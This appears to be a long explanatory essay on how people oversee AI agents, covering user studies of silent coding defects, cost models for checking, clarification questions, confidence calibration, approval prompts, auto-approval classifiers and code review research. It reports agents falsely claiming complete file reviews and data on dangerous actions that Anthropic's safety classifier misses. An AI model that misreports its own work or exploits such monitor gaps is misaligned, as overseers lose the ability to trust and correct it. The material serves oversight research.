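In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested how well people catch an agent's silent errors. They began by interviewing 12 regular users of AI tools. One said they check the work at first and hand it over entirely "once I know it is doing a good job". Another became careful again only after an AI system cited an article that did not exist.

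The experiment had 36 participants, aged 19 to 35 and mostly intermediate Python programmers, who completed six short tasks each. In every task, the participant asked an agent to write one function. They could then read, edit and run the code or question the agent. The code had to pass an automatic check before they handed it in, and the instructions warned that this check covered only basic functionality. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a silent defect that passed the check in two, and failed the check in the other two, where a comment explained the problem. The order of the three conditions varied between participants.

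One task was to add up a member's charges, and the defective version ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Anyone who entered a charge and an equal refund would have seen a positive balance instead of zero. Nine of 12 people resolved this defect. In another task, the program had to merge overlapping classes in the same room, but it also merged back-to-back classes because the code used "less than or equal to" instead of "less than". Only one of 12 people resolved that defect.

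Participants resolved 28 of the 71 silent defects with a result (39%). Very few of the other 43 remained unresolved because the participant did only the required check.

| What the participant did | Unresolved defects |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required check | 6 |
| Checked in a general way, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
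| Produced evidence of the defect and did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect and did not manage to fix it | 4 |

People miss errors partly because they check too little, but in more than half of the misses they did check, in a way that had little chance of exposing the defect. Some asked the agent to look over its own code or to handle the edge cases. One participant instead noticed that the supplied example never tested whether the program ignored capital letters, tried that case and saw it fail.

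Participants seldom knew that they had missed something. In 34 of the 43 misses (79%), they rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first three tasks, average confidence was only slightly higher among people who had resolved the defect (4.30) than among those who had missed it (4.12). Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, averaging 4.14 for resolved defects and 3.49 for missed ones. These ratings were useful mainly when compared with the same person's other ratings, because people may use the scale differently.

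Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on a task when they found the defect and 5.8 minutes when they missed it. Some of the extra five minutes must have gone to repairing and retesting the code, so the difference in checking time was smaller. Participants who resolved a defect spent 62% of their time not typing, compared with 43% for those who missed it, which is consistent with more reading and thinking. Neither eye movements nor heart measurements reliably showed that someone was about to miss a defect.

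Python beginners resolved 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, which agrees with the older finding that practice alone does not eliminate complacency.

Participants may have improved more from seeing their own mistakes than from practice. After the first three tasks, the researchers showed everyone how their solutions had performed. Participants then resolved 51% of silent defects, up from 28%. They did not check more often in the second half, but they were better at recognising a defect when their checks exposed one. Because every participant saw their results, familiarity with the tasks could also explain the improvement. Their confidence on these tasks barely changed, from 4.17 to 4.09.

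A visible failure seemed to sharpen people's attention only briefly. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 (9.1%) when one correct task came in between. Those 11 results came from six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the finding suggestive. The size of the drop is another reason for doubt. Overall, participants resolved about 40% of silent defects, whether the visible failure came before or after. If a failure sharpens attention and the effect then wears off, the rate should return to about 40%, but in this group it fell much further. The contrast comes more from the poor results of these six people than from unusual alertness in everyone else.

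The agent in this study was wrong in four of six tasks, so its work was not "usually right". Research on rare targets suggests that people would miss a larger share of errors from an agent that made one error in fifty tasks. On the other hand, participants had little at stake. One said the tasks felt unimportant and that they would check more carefully if the consequences were serious.

### How developers check agents at work

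Developers who use agents in their jobs mostly check the work afterwards. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) is based on interviews in July and August 2025 with 17 developers, 12 of whom used agents daily. Before a run, they set limits on what the agent could do and often drafted a plan with it. They rarely watched it work, and most never went out of their way to read its reasoning. Some noticed trouble from indirect signs, such as a run taking unusually long.

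The developers had practical reasons for this. They had learned to split their work into small pieces, so many runs ended before there was much to watch. Correcting an agent partway through a run was also unreliable. One developer found that an agent seldom got back on track, and so preferred to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again.

Developers also found the finished code hard to review, because they understood code less well when they had not written it. One spent a long time working out how to change a font size. Each time the agent fixed something, they felt they had to review everything again in case it had changed other parts. They therefore relied on four shortcuts: they assumed the agent had followed its plan, treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, skimmed summaries and code for anything odd, and trusted the agent on subjects they did not know.

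All four work much of the time, and each lets through a particular kind of error. The agent that built a website in the wrong folder could have followed a sensible plan throughout. Every silent defect in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues passed its automatic check. Someone who skims a large block of moved code will probably miss that "break" has become "continue". One developer reviewed every line of a feature, thought the lines "looked legit", and released it, although it was written in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier.

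How closely these developers checked depended on the purpose of the code. One read and approved every line because colleagues relied on that developer's exact knowledge of the code to make decisions. Another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype for a demonstration. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. They use economist Herbert Simon's term "bounded rationality", which means that people settle for a good-enough decision because finding the best one would take too much time or information. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the interviewers. The developers mostly gave agents small tasks, so people who delegate work that runs for many hours may have different habits.

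### When checking less makes sense

If errors are rare and cheap, reading everything closely is a poor use of time. A check is worth making when

p × r × h > k

where *p* is the chance that the work contains an error, *r* is the chance that the check finds it, *h* is the harm that finding it now would prevent, and *k* is the cost of the check. In the hypothetical office, agents get 2% of tasks wrong, and an error that goes unnoticed for 72 hours does $1,440 of harm. If a reviewer finds 39% of errors, as the participants in the coding experiment did, a check is worth about $11, or 11 minutes of a person's time at $60 an hour. With an error rate of 0.2%, it is worth about one minute. But if the error could send $50,000 to the wrong account, a check at the original error rate is worth $390, or more than six hours. Somebody who skims the routine tasks and studies the payment is using their time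 well, even if an error occasionally gets past.

A missed error therefore doesn't prove complacency. Merritt and colleagues consider it somewhat circular to infer complacency only from failures, and note that other researchers compare how often a person checks with how often they ideally should. By that standard, someone who checks as often as they should can miss the same error as someone who is complacent, so telling them apart requires evidence other than the miss.

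One sign that people are saving effort sensibly is that they check more when errors become more likely or more harmful. The developers who read production code line by line but let prototypes through did this. The people with the constant routine in the flight simulator apparently did not, since they were no better at catching its misses when it made seven per block than when it made two. This isn't conclusive, because nobody had told them how much a missed malfunction mattered compared with bad steering.

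If people skim by choice, we would expect them to know it and to be less sure of the result. One user told Dissanayake and colleagues that they knew perfectly well when they were not evaluating an agent's output, and called it a problem of discipline. Another said they might not notice when busy. The confidence ratings in the coding experiment seem to fit the second account better, because a participant who had decided that the task did not deserve a proper check had no reason to be almost certain that the code met every requirement.

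The calculation also depends on knowing the error rate, which people usually estimate from the errors they find. Suppose the agents make ten errors a week, an error rate of 2%, and the office's reviewers catch four. The agents then appear to get only 0.8% of tasks wrong. If the reviewers relax and catch only two, the apparent rate falls to 0.4%, although the agents are no better than before. Each fall makes a further cut in checking look reasonable, and people can't correct the estimate without finding the errors they are missing.

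## Questions, uncertainty flags and approval prompts

People who find few errors tend to check less, so they need some other cue to look closely at the right moment. An agent can provide one during the run by asking a question when the instructions are unclear, flagging work that may be wrong, or showing an approval prompt before a specific action. Each interruption uses some of the person's attention, and people respond less carefully once most interruptions have proved unnecessary.

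### When an agent should ask

When instructions are incomplete, an agent must either ask or make an assumption. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, give the example of an agent that spends 30 actions building a quarterly report for calendar quarters when the user meant fiscal quarters. A question at the second step would have saved all that work. Asking is worthwhile when

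p × h > k

where *p* is the chance that the assumption is wrong, *h* is the extra cost of finding out late, and *k* is the cost of interrupting. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the user meant fiscal quarters, and a wrong guess would cost them an hour. The expected loss from guessing is 12 minutes, so a question that takes three minutes of their time is worth asking. If the chance is only 2%, the expected loss is 1.2 minutes, and the agent should go ahead and state its assumption in the result. The cost of interrupting includes the time the user needs to get back into their other work, as well as any time the agent spends waiting. An agent can reduce both by asking all its questions together before it starts.

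A question is useful only if the user can answer it. *Asking What Matters* (2026), a study of underspecified programming tasks, therefore examines what makes questions answerable and which answers help. It also warns that extra questions waste the user's effort and fill the agent's context with irrelevant material, which offsets whatever the agent learns from them.

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much questions can help. Its 100 programming tasks were based on real jobs from Upwork, a freelance marketplace, that each paid at least $4,000. The agent received an incomplete request and could question a simulated client, a language model that had the full requirements, for any number of rounds. It then wrote the software without further help. A task counted as a success only if the software passed every acceptance test.

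| Model | No questions | Questions first | Full requirements from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Asking questions closed 62% of the gap between an incomplete and a complete request for the first model and 52% for the second. Most users would probably see a smaller gain. The tests depended on details such as how to start the program and what its output should look like, and agents had instructions to ask about them. An agent that couldn't ask had to guess any that were missing from its files. The simulated client also knew every answer from the start, which real clients often don't. In the original conversations, about 31% of the requirements clients added after their first request came after the first quarter of the conversation.

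Gulati and colleagues tested how quickly an answer to an agent's question loses its value. They removed a piece of information from each of 84 tasks, prevented the agent from asking for it, and supplied it at a set point in the run. On MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of short tasks with real software tools, agents that never learned the missing goal succeeded at least once in three attempts 40% of the time, compared with 80% for agents given complete instructions. The success rate was 78% when agents learned the goal 10% of the way through the run and 50% when they learned it 30% of the way through. By 70% of the way through, learning the goal no longer helped. Information about missing inputs, such as which data source to use, lost its value more gradually.

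These results come from only 18 combinations of task and model, and the other benchmarks showed different patterns. On SWE-Bench Pro, a code-repair benchmark, learning the goal 90% of the way through still raised success from 46% to 71%. That contradicts the paper's abstract, which says that any clarification after the midpoint is worse than none. On a third benchmark, of simulated office work, agents failed so often that timing made no clear difference. Early answers are still the safer choice, because delay never reliably helped and wasted work increased with delay on all three benchmarks.

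Left to themselves, agents tend to ask late or not at all. Gulati and colleagues ran three models, which newer ones have since overtaken, through 100 sessions each of the simulated office work. GPT-5.2 asked a question in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

### Which questions to ask

An agent can't settle everything at the start. The tasks in Scale AI's *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) contain gaps and contradictions that come to light only as the agent explores the files. The benchmark scores agents on two shares: precision, the share of their questions that address a real gap, and recall, the share of the gaps they ask about. It combines the two as

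score = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

An agent that asks 20 questions to cover four gaps has perfect recall but only 20% precision, so its F1 score is 33%. An agent that asks four questions and covers three of the gaps scores 75%.

According to *CONTRA* (2026), agents that decide for themselves when to ask often fail to ask necessary questions. ClarifyGPT, an older method, has the model write several versions of a program and asks about differences in their behaviour, but many of these questions are unnecessary. *CONTRA* introduces a method that filters out unnecessary questions. This method had the best balance of precision and recall with all four agents in the comparison.

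Filtering can't help when the agent doesn't realise it has made an assumption. In the rule for asking, *p* is the agent's own estimate, and an agent that has never considered fiscal quarters will in effect set it to zero. *HiL-Bench* describes agents that are confident in wrong beliefs and don't notice that they are missing information. Training can reduce the problem. *HiL-Bench* also reports that rewarding a mid-sized model for good questions improved both its questions and its success rate, including on kinds of work the training had not covered.

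Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the company's own agent, Claude Code, asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. Its most common reason for stopping was to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), followed by gathering diagnostic information or test results (21%), clarifying a vague request (13%), obtaining passwords or other access (12%) and getting approval (11%). Claude itself sorted the stops into these groups. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, so the rise with complexity is only weak evidence that it knows when to ask.

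### Confidence in finished work

An uncertainty flag marks finished work that the agent rates as doubtful. How literally users can take the agent's stated confidence depends on its calibration, which is how closely that confidence matches how often the agent is right. When a well-calibrated agent gives 100 results 80% confidence each, about 80 of them are correct.

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had an agent change code for 100 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro. A second copy of the same model then inspected each change and estimated the chance that it was correct.

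| Model | Average confidence | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

Newer models have replaced all three, but *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also found that agents' confidence exceeded their success rate under each of three estimation methods. The paper suggests that once an agent has committed to an action, it tends to justify the action rather than criticise it.

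A user can correct for steady overconfidence. If past results marked "75%" were right 30% of the time, the user can read 75 as 30. Confidence that doesn't separate good work from bad is harder to fix. Researchers measure this separation with the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct result received a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The second copies in the study by Kaddour and colleagues scored between 0.51 and 0.58.

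Agents do better on some other kinds of work. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, tested 16 systems on audits of patient records and found values from 0.56 to 0.71. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, gave five open-weight models hard research questions and found an average of 0.85 for the confidence stated at the last step. One possible reason is that an agent searching for a fact can often find a page that confirms its answer, whereas reading a code change may not reveal whether it works. The studies also used different models, which may explain part of the difference.

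Confidence is much less informative while the agent is still working. Halfway through the research runs, none of the uncertainty measures Li, Yu and colleagues tried had an average AUROC above 0.60. They attribute this mainly to agents changing direction. One agent had to identify a headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. Its confidence fell from 70% to 55% over four searches, but the fourth search then led it to the right man. A flag at that step would have interrupted a run that was about to succeed. Kaddour and colleagues similarly found that confidence usually fell during coding runs, by about as much in successful runs as in failed ones.

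How the estimate is requested also matters. When Kaddour and colleagues told the second copy to look for bugs before giving its estimate, the share of failed tasks that received at least 70% confidence fell from 72% to 45%. In one task, a reviewer without this instruction gave 85% to a one-line addition that looked sensible. The reviewer told to look for bugs gave it 25%, after finding that another part of the program would still leave out the new field. But GPT-5.2-Codex's confidence fell equally on good and bad work, so a simple numerical correction would have worked as well. The other two models' confidence fell more on bad work, though the difference could be due to chance.

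### Why most flags are false alarms

Even a good flag will mostly mark correct work if errors are rare. Suppose agents get 2% of 1,000 items wrong, and a flag catches 80% of the wrong items but also marks 10% of the correct ones. It would mark 16 wrong items and 98 correct ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Correct | 98 | 882 | 980 |
| Total | 114 | 886 | 1,000 |

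Only 16 of the 114 flags (14%) are right. If the agents got 20% of the items wrong, 67% of the flags would be right. A team that switches to a better agent may therefore find that its flags are right less often, even though the flagging method detects errors as well as before.

A flag that is right 14% of the time is still useful, because a flagged item is seven times as likely to be wrong as an item picked at random. In the hypothetical office, checking a random item was worth about 11 minutes of a reviewer's time. Checking a flagged item is worth about 79 minutes, and checking an unflagged one is worth less than three.

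People rarely respond to alarms this way. After many false alarms, they tend to ignore later ones, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995) found that most people responded to alarms about as often as the alarms were true. A reviewer who did the same here would open 14% of the flagged items and find, at best, about two of the 20 errors.

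A flag that catches fewer errors could therefore lead reviewers to find more of them. A stricter flag might catch half of the wrong items but mark only 1% of the good ones. It would raise about 20 flags, half of them correct. A reviewer who opened half of the flags would find up to five errors, more than twice as many as with the more sensitive flag. A reviewer who opened every flag would find more errors with the sensitive one, so the right setting depends on how many flags reviewers actually open.

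No setting will reliably catch an error that the agent is confident about. Agents also fail to mention gaps that are visible in their own logs. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked agents built on 12 models to review collections of files and report how they had scoped the review. In 67.9% of the 1,140 runs, the agent viewed none of the distinctive lines in at least one file. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the agent either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed to have read everything missed planted errors about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file.

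### How much work people must still review

Chatrath and colleagues, who work at Scale AI, used stated confidence to estimate how much human review a company would need in order to reach a given reliability. In their 750 audits, an agent answered questions such as whether an intensive-care patient had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The plan was to accept answers above a confidence threshold and send the rest to a person. The reliability of the whole arrangement is then

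R = c × a + (1 − c) × b

where *c* is the share of answers accepted without review, *a* is the share of those that are right, and *b* is the share of reviewed answers that end up right. Chatrath and colleagues chose each system's threshold on half of the audits and tested it on the other half. A system passed if they could be 95% confident that its reliability was at least 76%.

GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate without human review, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To pass, GPT-5.4 needed people to review 39.2% of its answers. Sonnet 5 needed review of only 29.6% because its confidence values separated right answers from wrong ones better. Such comparisons are rough because a system that uses few distinct confidence values offers few thresholds to choose from. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five values and could pass only if people reviewed every answer.

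Nobody reviewed the answers. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that 90% of those sent for review would end up right, and calculated how far this figure could fall before each system failed. For Sonnet 5 the limit was 68%. If the agent was about as accurate in the second half of the audits as in the first, roughly 46% of the answers it sent for review were already right. To reach 68%, reviewers would have to correct about 40% of the wrong answers without making any of the right ones wrong. Programmers in the coding experiment managed 39%, so the result could fail if reviewers did no better.

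The savings shrink quickly as the target rises. At a target of 85%, every system needed people to review more than 90% of its answers. This is partly due to the assumption that 10% of reviewed answers stay wrong, which keeps accuracy from exceeding 90% however many answers people review.

### Approval prompts

An approval prompt appears before the agent acts, so it can prevent irreversible harm. It is less useful against silent errors, because it shows the user an action rather than the finished work. A user might have approved every command in the geocoding job without learning that 204 shows would have no coordinates.

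By default, Claude Code asks for approval before it runs a command or changes a file, but users can turn on automatic approval. In Anthropic's February 2026 usage study, people with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in roughly 20% of sessions, while people with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

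Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which experienced users stop approving each step and instead intervene when something goes wrong. But interruptions could rise even if people caught fewer problems, because users with automatic approval have to interrupt to stop a bad action that they could otherwise have refused at a prompt.

The same study covered almost a million tool calls (single uses of a tool by an agent) from customers who connect their own software to Claude. About 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. A system that asked only about irreversible actions would therefore interrupt people far less than one that asked about every action. But 0.8% of this sample is still about 8,000 actions, and the percentage doesn't show how much harm they could do.

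These figures come from Anthropic, cover only its own models, and date from late 2025 and early 2026. Claude classified the tool calls, and privacy rules prevented Anthropic's staff from checking the underlying data by hand. Anthropic could not always tell whether an action was real or part of a test, or whether somebody reviewed the work later. The sample counts calls rather than runs, so it gives extra weight to agents that take many small steps. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, where many mistakes are easy to reverse.

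People may also stop paying attention to the prompts they do receive. According to company figures in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accept 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic describes approval fatigue, in which people who keep clicking "approve" stop looking closely at what they approve. The 93% figure alone doesn't establish this, because most of the actions may have deserved approval. To measure fatigue, researchers would need to know how many harmful actions people let through.

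### Classifiers that replace prompts

Some companies now use a second model to decide which of an agent's actions to stop. In Claude Code's auto mode, edits inside the user's project and harmless actions such as reading files run immediately. A classifier examines the rest in two stages. A quick filter blocks anything suspicious, and a slower check then reconsiders whatever the filter blocked. Both stages receive the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't help get an action approved.

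| Anthropic's test | Number of actions | Filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions by staff: wrongly blocked | 10,000 | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real actions that went too far: missed | 52 | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial attempts to leak data: missed | 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms, but it also releases some dangerous actions that the filter had caught. The 17% rate comes from only 52 real cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as approved by the user. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (the pull request) has not agreed to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic says auto mode is safer than running with no prompts but does not replace careful human review of high-stakes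 systems.

The base-rate problem applies here too. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, 10,000 actions would produce about eight correct blocks and 40 false ones. But the false alarms take up little human attention, because each block goes back to the agent with a reason and the agent usually finds another way. A person has to step in only after three blocks in a row or 20 in total.

Cursor, which makes a programming tool, has a similar system. According to company figures in Gomes and McPeak's *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, it blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and about 7% of chats have at least one interruption. Unlike Anthropic's classifier, Cursor's can open files to see what a command would do. Gomes and McPeak don't report how many dangerous actions it misses, so the figures show that users are rarely interrupted but not how much risk remains.

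### How often to check in

Somebody who delegates a long run can also look in at regular intervals, whether or not the agent calls. Reviewing too often wastes the person's time, and reviewing too rarely lets the agent build on its mistakes. Suppose a person reviews the work every *T* hours and each review costs *C*. The agent makes *L* errors per hour, and every hour of work built on an error costs *w* to redo. Errors are equally likely at any point between two reviews, so on average an error spoils *T*/2 hours of work before the next one. For each hour that the agent works,

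cost = C/T + L × w × T/2

A longer interval lowers the first term and raises the second. The total is lowest where its slope is zero, which means that C/T² = Lw/2, and so

T = √(2C/(Lw))

Engineers use essentially the same formula to decide how often a long computation should save its progress. If a review takes 10 minutes, the agent makes one error every 20 hours (*L* = 0.05), and each spoiled hour takes an hour of the person's time (*w* = 1), the best interval between reviews is about 2.6 hours.

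| Hours between reviews | Reviewing (minutes per hour of agent work) | Spoiled work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 1.5 | 11.5 |
| 2.6 | 3.8 | 3.9 | 7.7 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 6.0 | 8.5 |
| 8 | 1.3 | 12.0 | 13.3 |

The total changes little between 2.6 and 4 hours, so a rough estimate of the error rate is good enough. Like the earlier cost model, the formula doesn't suit actions that do all their harm at once.

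It also assumes that every review catches every error. If each review catches an error with probability *r*, the error survives an average of (1 − r)/r reviews before somebody finds it. It then spoils T × (1/r − 1/2) hours of work on average, and the best interval becomes

T = √(C/(Lw × (1/r − 1/2)))

If reviewers catch 39% of errors, as the programmers in the coding experiment did, the best interval falls to about 1.3 hours. The total time lost roughly doubles, to 16 minutes per hour of agent work.

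This calculation treats each review as an independent chance to catch the error, which is doubtful. A reviewer who missed an error because they didn't know the programming language will probably miss it again an hour later. Some errors are also much harder to see than others. In the coding experiment, nine of 12 people resolved one defect and one of 12 resolved another. If each review caught these two defects at those rates, they would last an average of about six intervals. The formula gives about two if it uses the average catch rate for both. When reviewers keep missing the same error, a different kind of check will help more than repeating the same kind of review.

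Frequent reviews can also make people less attentive. With one review every 1.3 hours, about 94% of the intervals would contain no new error. The reviewer would be much like the operators in the flight simulator, who monitored a reliable routine while doing other work.

In practice, many organisations give their agents much less autonomy. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed people who build agents and analysed the 86 systems already in use or in trials. In 68% of these systems, the agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate the results. The teams interviewed for the study had deliberately given up some capability to keep control, and reliability was still their biggest development problem.

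The survey ran from July to October 2025 and reached people largely through the researchers' own events and professional networks. Pan and colleagues therefore treat the results as evidence of how teams approach the problem rather than as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. The longest stretches that agents work alone have also grown. According to Anthropic, the median Claude Code turn stayed at around 45 seconds between October 2025 and January 2026, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. Several of the teams Pan and colleagues interviewed released their agents to their own employees first, because mistakes there did less harm and more people were available to catch them.

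## Changes laid out for review

Someone who checks on an agent every few hours still has to find the mistakes in its work, and the form of that work affects how hard they are to find. Programmers have long experience with this problem, because they routinely read each other's changes before adding them to a shared program. They usually read a diff, which shows only what changed, rather than the whole program. The diff is part of a pull request, which also includes a description, the results of automatic tests and a place to comment on each line. Once a reviewer approves the request, somebody merges it, which makes the changes part of the main version.

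### What a diff shows and what it leaves out

A typical diff lists the altered files in alphabetical order and shows removed lines in red and added lines in green, with a few unchanged lines around them for context. A reviewer can therefore check a ten-line change to a million-line program in minutes and see that the agent edited nothing else. The developer who felt obliged to recheck everything after each of an agent's fixes could have used a diff to see whether other parts had changed, though not whether they still worked.

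A change can break code that nobody edited, and the diff doesn't show that code. Suppose an agent alters a function so that it returns prices with tax included. The edit looks sensible, but the invoice program, which isn't in the diff, adds tax to whatever price it receives, so customers start paying tax twice.

A diff also contains only the code, not the results of running it. A reviewer can read a database query without learning that it takes 40 minutes on the real data or returns nothing for a third of the customers.

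Omitted work is even harder to spot. In the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, the agent wrote a function that ignored refunds. No line in it looked suspicious, because the mistake was a missing subtraction. A reviewer can find this kind of error only by comparing the diff with what the user asked for.

Small changes with a single purpose are easier to review. A reviewer can look up every use of one altered function, but probably not every use of thirty. They can also check whether each line serves the stated purpose. When one pull request renames variables, moves files and fixes a bug, the fix may be only six of the 600 changed lines.

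### What reviewers find

Companies review code for reasons besides catching errors. *First Come First Served* (Fregnan, Braz and colleagues, 2022) summarises studies at Microsoft and Google which found that review spreads knowledge through a team and gives its members a sense of shared ownership. The Google study, *Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018), drew on 12 interviews, a survey with 44 respondents and the logs of 9 million reviewed changes. Changes at Google are small, with a median of 24 lines altered, and the median wait for a review is under four hours.

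Most problems that reviewers raise do not affect what the program does. *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, by Mäntylä and Lassenius, classified 759 defects from nine industrial and 23 student reviews. About 75% had no effect on the software's visible behaviour, and fixing them made the code easier to understand or modify. *Investigating Code Review Practices in Defective Files* found the same emphasis in 11,736 reviews from Qt, an open-source project, where reviewers' concerns rarely involved incorrect logic. Files later found to be defective had also tended to get less rigorous reviews. A long list of comments about names and layout is therefore poor evidence that anyone checked the logic.

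These studies counted only what reviewers found. To measure what reviewers miss, Fregnan and colleagues planted two bugs in a change to five short Java files and asked 106 people, mostly software developers, to review it. The researchers did not mention the bugs. One bug denied a 10% discount to customers at membership level 2, because the code tested for levels above 2. A comment just above that code gave the correct rule. The other bug doubled the shipping cost for customers in the UK. Each bug was missed by about half of the reviewers, and 30 people found neither.

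The order of the files affected how many people found the discount bug. When its file came first, 34 of 56 people found the bug, compared with 18 of 50 when it came last, so the odds of finding it were 64% lower in the last position. For the shipping bug, 26 of 50 found it when its file came first and 24 of 56 when it came last, a difference that could easily be chance. On average, participants had the first file on their screens for 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1. Nearly three-quarters of them thought the position of the discount bug hadn't affected whether they found it.

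Fregnan and colleagues examined 219,476 pull requests from 138 Java projects and found that files later in the list received fewer comments, even after they allowed for the size of each file's changes and whether it was a test. The files' alphabetical order has nothing to do with risk, so whoever submits a change can help by telling the reviewer which file to read first.

### How much a reviewer can read

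The best-known numerical limits for code review come from a study at Cisco. Over ten months, 50 developers reviewed every change to a teleconferencing product, in 2,500 reviews covering 3.2 million lines. According to AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*, reviewers found far fewer defects per thousand lines once a change exceeded 200 lines. The article recommends reading at most 200 to 400 lines at a time, no faster than 400 to 500 lines an hour, for no more than about an hour. Mike Conley, a developer who summarised the study, reports that when reviewers read faster than 450 lines an hour, they found fewer defects per line than average in 87% of cases.

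All of these limits rest on one study by Smart Bear, which makes the review software that Cisco used. Smart Bear counted the defects that reviewers found but did not know how many there were in total. Reviewers may find less in a large change because they are tired, or because much of it is moved or repetitive code with few mistakes. Reading speed is also hard to interpret, because reviewers who find more defects spend more time writing them up. The one-hour limit comes largely from dividing 400 lines by 400 lines an hour, although the article also refers to other research on concentration. Cisco's reviews averaged 1,280 lines, so either people often exceeded the limits or a few enormous reviews raised the average. The advice is sensible, but the study does not establish a threshold at 200 or 400 lines.

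In about 15% of the Cisco reviews, the author had added notes to guide the reviewer, and reviewers found almost no defects in these changes. Authors may have discovered their own mistakes while writing the notes, or the notes may have led reviewers to stop thinking for themselves. A reading of 300 of these reviews showed that reviewers often argued with the notes and looked beyond them, so the article concludes that authors had caught their own mistakes. An agent can produce such notes for every change with almost no effort, so its notes are weaker evidence that anybody has rethought the work.

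Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026), in *Does Order Matter?*, studied request size in a larger sample of 330,343 pull requests from 182 projects. Each extra file in a request lowered the odds that a given file received a comment by about 8.7%. At that rate, going from two files to ten roughly halves the odds. The next request to change a file included a bug fix to it 56.7% of the time for the first file in a request, rising to 61.5% for the thirtieth. This increase is small, and because only large requests have a thirtieth file, it mixes the effect of position with the effect of size.

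More than 60% of files from requests with two or three files soon needed a fix, compared with 35.1% for requests with ten. Rahman, Codabux and Roy suggest that a very small change may give the reviewer too little context. Small requests may also be more common in parts of a program that change constantly and often need bug fixes. The method classifies more than half of the files as buggy, so it probably counts a lot of ordinary maintenance. I would not conclude that small changes are riskier, but there is little point in splitting work so finely that no piece makes sense on its own.

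### A 900-line change in six parts

An online shop might ask an agent to build a feature that lets staff give partial refunds. If the agent returns a single pull request that changes 900 lines in 16 files, a reviewer who reads 400 lines an hour will need two and a quarter hours to read it, and the code that calculates the refund will be somewhere in the middle. The shop could instead ask the agent to split the work into six pull requests.

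| Part | Purpose | Lines | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Move the existing price calculation into its own file | 280 | All existing tests still pass |
| 2 | Add a place in the database to store refunds | 70 | The change installs and uninstalls on a copy of the database |
| 3 | Calculate the refund | 150 | A charge and an equal refund leave a balance of zero |
| 4 | Send the refund to the payment company | 210 | Sending the same request twice pays the customer once |
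| 5 | Add a refund page for staff | 180 | Staff without permission can't open the page |
| 6 | Switch the page on | 10 | A trial refund works from start to finish |

The reviewer still has 900 lines to check, but can now give each part a different kind of attention. Part 1 should not change how the program behaves. Git, the most widely used version-control program, can colour moved lines differently from new ones, so a "break" that has become "continue" would stand out. The reviewer should read parts 3 and 4 slowly because they handle money, but can probably skim the page layout in part 5. If the agent waits for approval of part 3 before writing part 4, the reviewer can also catch a mistake in the calculation before other code depends on it.

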